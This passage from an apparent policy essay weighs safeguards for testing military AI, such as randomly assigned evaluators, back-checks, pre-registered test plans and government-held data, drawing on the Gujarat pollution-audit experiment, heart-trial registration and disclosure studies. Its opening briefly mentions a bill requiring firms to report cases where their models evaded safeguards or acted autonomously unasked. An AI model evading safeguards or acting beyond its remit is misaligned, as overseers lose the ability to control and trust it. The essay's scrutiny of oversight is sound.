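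A Senate bill from Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, would make some of that candour compulsory. Vincent reports that companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more would have to disclose past cases in which their models evaded safeguards or acted autonomously without being asked. They would also have to report any new vulnerability or worrying behaviour within seven days of finding it material. Officials would then learn from the firms how their systems fail without having to let them set the standard for passing.

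## Which safeguards have evidence behind them?

The Banks and Gillibrand bill would depend on AI companies reporting their own models' failures honestly. Regulators of polluting factories also struggle to get honest reports, and a team of economists ran a field experiment in India on how to reduce the problem. Nobody appears to have run a comparable experiment on military AI, so the best evidence on safeguards comes from factories, heart trials and laboratory games about giving advice.

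### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many highly polluting plants to have an outside auditor measure their emissions in three seasons each year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors who cheated could lose their licence, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Even so, plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues concluded in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that auditors were often skipping measurements.

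The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. About half the plants stayed under the old system. For the others, the researchers picked each plant's auditor at random and paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever the auditor reported. Staff from engineering colleges also made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These repeats are called back-checks. In the second year the researchers tied pay to accuracy, paying 52,500 rupees per audit to the most accurate half of the auditors and 35,000 to the least accurate quarter.

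Towards the end, the colleges visited plants under the old system too. Auditors there had reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that only 41% were. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that to about 5%. Better auditors cannot explain the result, because audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more violations at the plants under the new system.

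Actual pollution fell as well, by 0.21 standard deviations, but almost entirely at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator, which threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% where a plant exceeded it by less than 50%. Honest reports changed the plants' behaviour mainly where somebody was likely to act on them. The estimated average fall also depends on a few extreme plants, and roughly halves when the top 1% of readings are capped.

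The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot tell how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but it began at every plant in the new system at the same time. Over time, back-checkers might also start colluding with auditors. The package cost about $1,300 per plant, against a tentative estimate of $7,300 in benefits. Gujarat began assigning auditors at random across the state in 2015, using software to prevent officials from choosing who audited whom, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

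### Heart trials before and after registration

A drug trial's sponsor has less room to choose a flattering result if it must name the main outcome in advance. Since about 2000, researchers have done this on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public US register. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared 55 large US government-funded trials of heart drugs and supplements. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published later, two (8%) did. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

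Twelve of the 25 registered trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related outcome other than the main one. If the researchers had been free to present that as the main result, up to 14 of the 25 (56%) could have reported success, almost the same share as before 2000.

Kaplan and Irvin say they cannot show that registration caused the drop. In their sample, registration coincides exactly with the change of date, so anything else that changed around 2000 could be responsible. Ordinary heart care had improved, which made it harder for a new treatment to add much, and the institute had become more involved in running trials. Kaplan and Irvin found less support for two other explanations. The share of trials using a placebo barely changed, and a loss of industry backing does not explain the poor results, because companies contributed money or drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials. Disappointing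 results are also common in very large trials. In *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, only 33 of 120 such trials significantly favoured the treatment on the main outcome.

This is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment, but it concerns a problem that has already occurred in military testing. A plan fixed before the 1997 flight test would have required TRW to name the stretch of data it would score, or a rule for choosing it, before it knew where its software did well.

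### Disclosing a conflict of interest

Disclosing a conflict of interest is the cheapest remedy, but it can make advice worse. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports an experiment in which some participants guessed the value of jars of coins, with advice from others who had seen the jars up close. According to Cain's dissertation, the 147 students were split between the two roles, and in two of the three versions of the game the advisers earned more if the guesses were too high. In one of those two versions, the researchers told the guessers about this incentive. The disclosure led advisers to exaggerate more, and the guessers did not discount the advice enough to make up for it.

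Cain and his colleagues suggest that an adviser may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, or may exaggerate to offset the scepticism the warning is likely to cause.

Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, found the same effect with a different guessing game. When advisers had to disclose their conflict, 67% gave biased advice, compared with 33% when they didn't have to. In a second experiment, advisers could turn down the payment that created the conflict. 33% accepted it if they would have to disclose it, compared with 63% if they would not. With disclosure, the people they advised were also right more often, 35% of the time instead of 14%. Disclosure worked here because it discouraged advisers from taking on a conflict.

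Other experiments have found that disclosure reduces bias when advisers have a reputation to protect, when clients can punish them, or when a profession has strong norms about putting clients first. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, object that the advisers in those studies often knew their advice was false, which made the bias easy to identify and punish. Cain is defending his own earlier result, but the objection matters for military AI because engineers who honestly believe that one dry summer is typical would not be lying when they recommended a test with little fog. Concern for reputation may also reduce bias less in defence than in medicine, because rival buyers seldom see classified test results.

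These experiments were all games played for small sums, and a contracting officer with a lawyer may handle a disclosure better than a student in a coin-guessing game. Even so, the results suggest that an army should ask about conflicts of interest before it appoints anyone to write a test, while the firm can still choose to avoid them.

### Turning the remedies into military procedure

The table ranks six safeguards by the strength of the evidence, starting with the strongest. None of the evidence comes from weapons.

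| Safeguard | Evidence | Main cost | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators assigned and paid by neither the seller nor the programme office | Randomised field experiment, as part of a package | Higher fees and a central fund | Too few cleared evaluators |
| Repeat tests on a random sample | The same experiment and package | Extra range time | Checkers reuse the seller's data |
| Test plans fixed in advance | Before-and-after comparison, cause unproven | Staff time and less flexibility | Vague plans and private practice runs |
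| Government-held test data | Statistical reasoning, no field experiment | Collecting, labelling and replacing data | Leaks and repeated attempts |
| No bidding by firms that write the criteria | Indirect, from laboratory games | Loss of expert advice | The best-informed firms decline to help |
| Disclosure alone | Laboratory games with mixed results | Very low | More biased advice |

#### Assigning and paying evaluators

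Congress could charge every programme a fixed percentage and put the money in a fund, instead of billing each programme for its own operational test. The fund's managers would choose an evaluator at random from a list of qualified organisations. Honest evaluations would probably cost more, since the audit fee in Gujarat was nearly double what plants had been paying.

Choosing evaluators by lottery requires a large enough pool. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, but few organisations have both the security clearances and the skills to test a classified targeting model, and some of those also work for the vendor. The armed services could enlarge the pool by testing each other's systems. Navy testers, for example, already hold clearances and could evaluate an Army model, though they may not know how the Army fights. Whoever manages the fund should also have no stake in rapid adoption, which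 rules out the CDAO because it buys AI. DOT&E would be a better choice, but it would need to recover some of the staff it lost in 2025.

#### Repeating a sample of the tests

Back-checks deter cheating best when each evaluator does a lot of tests. If an evaluator falsifies ten reports and checkers repeat a random 20% of all tests, the chance that they catch at least one is about

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%.

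With only two false reports, it falls to

1 − 0.8² = 36%.

An organisation that tests two or three military systems a year would therefore need checks on more than a fifth of its work. It could afford this for benchmarks, which a second team can rerun in full. Field trials cost far more to repeat, so checkers might repeat only a few randomly chosen scenarios.

The Gujarat colleges took their own samples from the same outlets and chimneys. A military back-check likewise needs to collect fresh data, or at least start from the raw recordings, which the TRW reviews did not do.

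#### Fixing the test plan

Before a test, the evaluator would record the measure, the mix of conditions, the number of runs and the pass mark. DOT&E already approves test plans for major programmes before testing starts, but this safeguard is missing from benchmarks and from most purchases through the rapid pathways. Writing the plan takes staff time. Testers also need to be able to change it when equipment breaks or the enemy adopts a new tactic, and they could do so as long as they recorded the date and the reason.

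A plan that promises only "adequate accuracy" sets no real constraint. A vendor could also run the test privately ten times and register the plan only after the model passes. Secrecy is a further problem, since Kaplan and Irvin could do their study only because the register is public. The Pentagon could reduce this problem by publishing a digital fingerprint of each classified plan, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone edits the file. GAO auditors with clearances could later confirm that the testers had used the original plan, but outsiders would still not know whether the plan was good.

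#### Keeping the data in government hands

The Pentagon's manual already requires held-out test data, but the services label and store their data differently. Courtney points out that a service taking over another's model may have to reformat its own test data before it can check the model. He considers standard documentation for datasets and models the most useful fix.

Secret data also wears out with use, because each score tells the vendor something. Suppose a vendor submits 20 versions of a detector that are all right 80% of the time, and the government scores them on the same 400 images. Chance alone will spread the scores by about two percentage points. If the versions' mistakes are unrelated, the best of the 20 will typically score about

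80% + 1.87 × 2% ≈ 84%.

A vendor that tests many versions of a system on the same images could offer one that scored well by chance as an improvement. The government can prevent this by limiting the number of attempts and testing the best-scoring version on new images, but it will have to keep paying people to collect and label those images.

#### Separating writers from bidders

A bar on bidding would stop a firm that writes the criteria for a class of systems from selling such systems for some years. Conflict-of-interest rules already let officials impose such a bar on some contracts, but they miss much unpaid committee work. The evidence for a general bar is indirect. In Sah and Loewenstein's study, advisers gave better advice when they turned down a payment that created a conflict of interest. In the Gujarat study, back-checkers came from colleges licensed for a different class of plant,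 so they could not compete for the audits they were checking. Neither study tested a bar by itself.

Under such a rule, Scale AI would have had to choose in 2024 between writing the Pentagon's language-model tests and selling it language-model products. It might well have chosen the sales, in which case the Pentagon would have lost Scale's testing tools and trained reviewers. Firms could also evade the rule through a subsidiary or a former employee. A milder rule would let vendors submit evidence, under their own names, about how systems fail, but let officials choose the measures and pass marks.

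### How current proposals compare

NIST's AI Technology Evaluation platform is one way for the government to hold the test data. NIST sells no models and buys no weapons, which gives it an advantage over Scale AI and the CDAO. But Kelley reports that the platform will grade models only in "select areas", and a good score will help an army only if those areas resemble its own work. As a civilian agency, NIST is also unlikely to hold much classified imagery. The Pentagon would still have to collect the foggy pictures and decide how many missed vehicles it could accept.

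The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) take over the lead on benchmarks from vendors, test models before awarding contracts and again after deployment, and keep a central repository of tests and results. A CDAO team would attack each model to look for weaknesses. The plan also calls for measuring how well people and AI perform together. In one DARPA project on air combat, test pilots often overrode the software too early because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics, a problem that testing the software alone would not have revealed.

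This plan would give the government control of more of the tests and data, and it calls for standard safety thresholds. It does less about who judges the models, since the CDAO would both buy and test them, and it includes neither random assignment nor back-checks by an outside body. It may also be underfunded. The federation asks for an extra $10 million for staff, benchmarks and simulators, but says benchmarking an advanced model can cost millions, so the money might cover only a few models a year.

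The Banks and Gillibrand bill has the weakest support from this evidence. It would give the defence secretary 180 days to write reporting rules for large AI contractors. The contractors would have to disclose their security practices and who can access their models' weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), report thefts and similar incidents within 72 hours, and certify at least every 90 days that their information is still accurate. The bill was only a proposal in the Senate when Vincent reported on it on 8 October 2026.

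Reports of this kind are more useful than a declaration of interest, because the buyer learns about specific failures. But Gujarat's auditors also filed formal reports under threat of penalties, and nearly a third of their readings were falsely favourable. The contractors would also have some discretion, because the seven-day deadline for reporting a vulnerability or worrying behaviour starts only once the company finds the issue material. A slow internal review would therefore delay the report. Congress could strengthen the bill by letting government inspectors compare a random sample of each company's internal incident logs with what it reported. The inspectors would need clearances and enough technical skill to read the logs, and the companies would want protection for their trade secrets.

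Congress has already passed some testing provisions in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, signed on 18 December 2025. According to Courtney, section 1533 required the Pentagon to set up a team by June 2026 to develop a department-wide framework for assessing AI models, including performance standards and testing procedures. Section 1534 requires "sandboxes", isolated environments for trying out AI. Two other sections cover security threats such as tampering with a model.

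Fixed test plans, independent evaluators and back-checks would fit naturally in the framework. Courtney warns that the act does not tell the services how to carry out its requirements. By his account, it also leaves the content of the standards to the department. The Barrier Removal Board could probably waive a back-check that appeared only in the framework, but not one that Congress wrote into the law.
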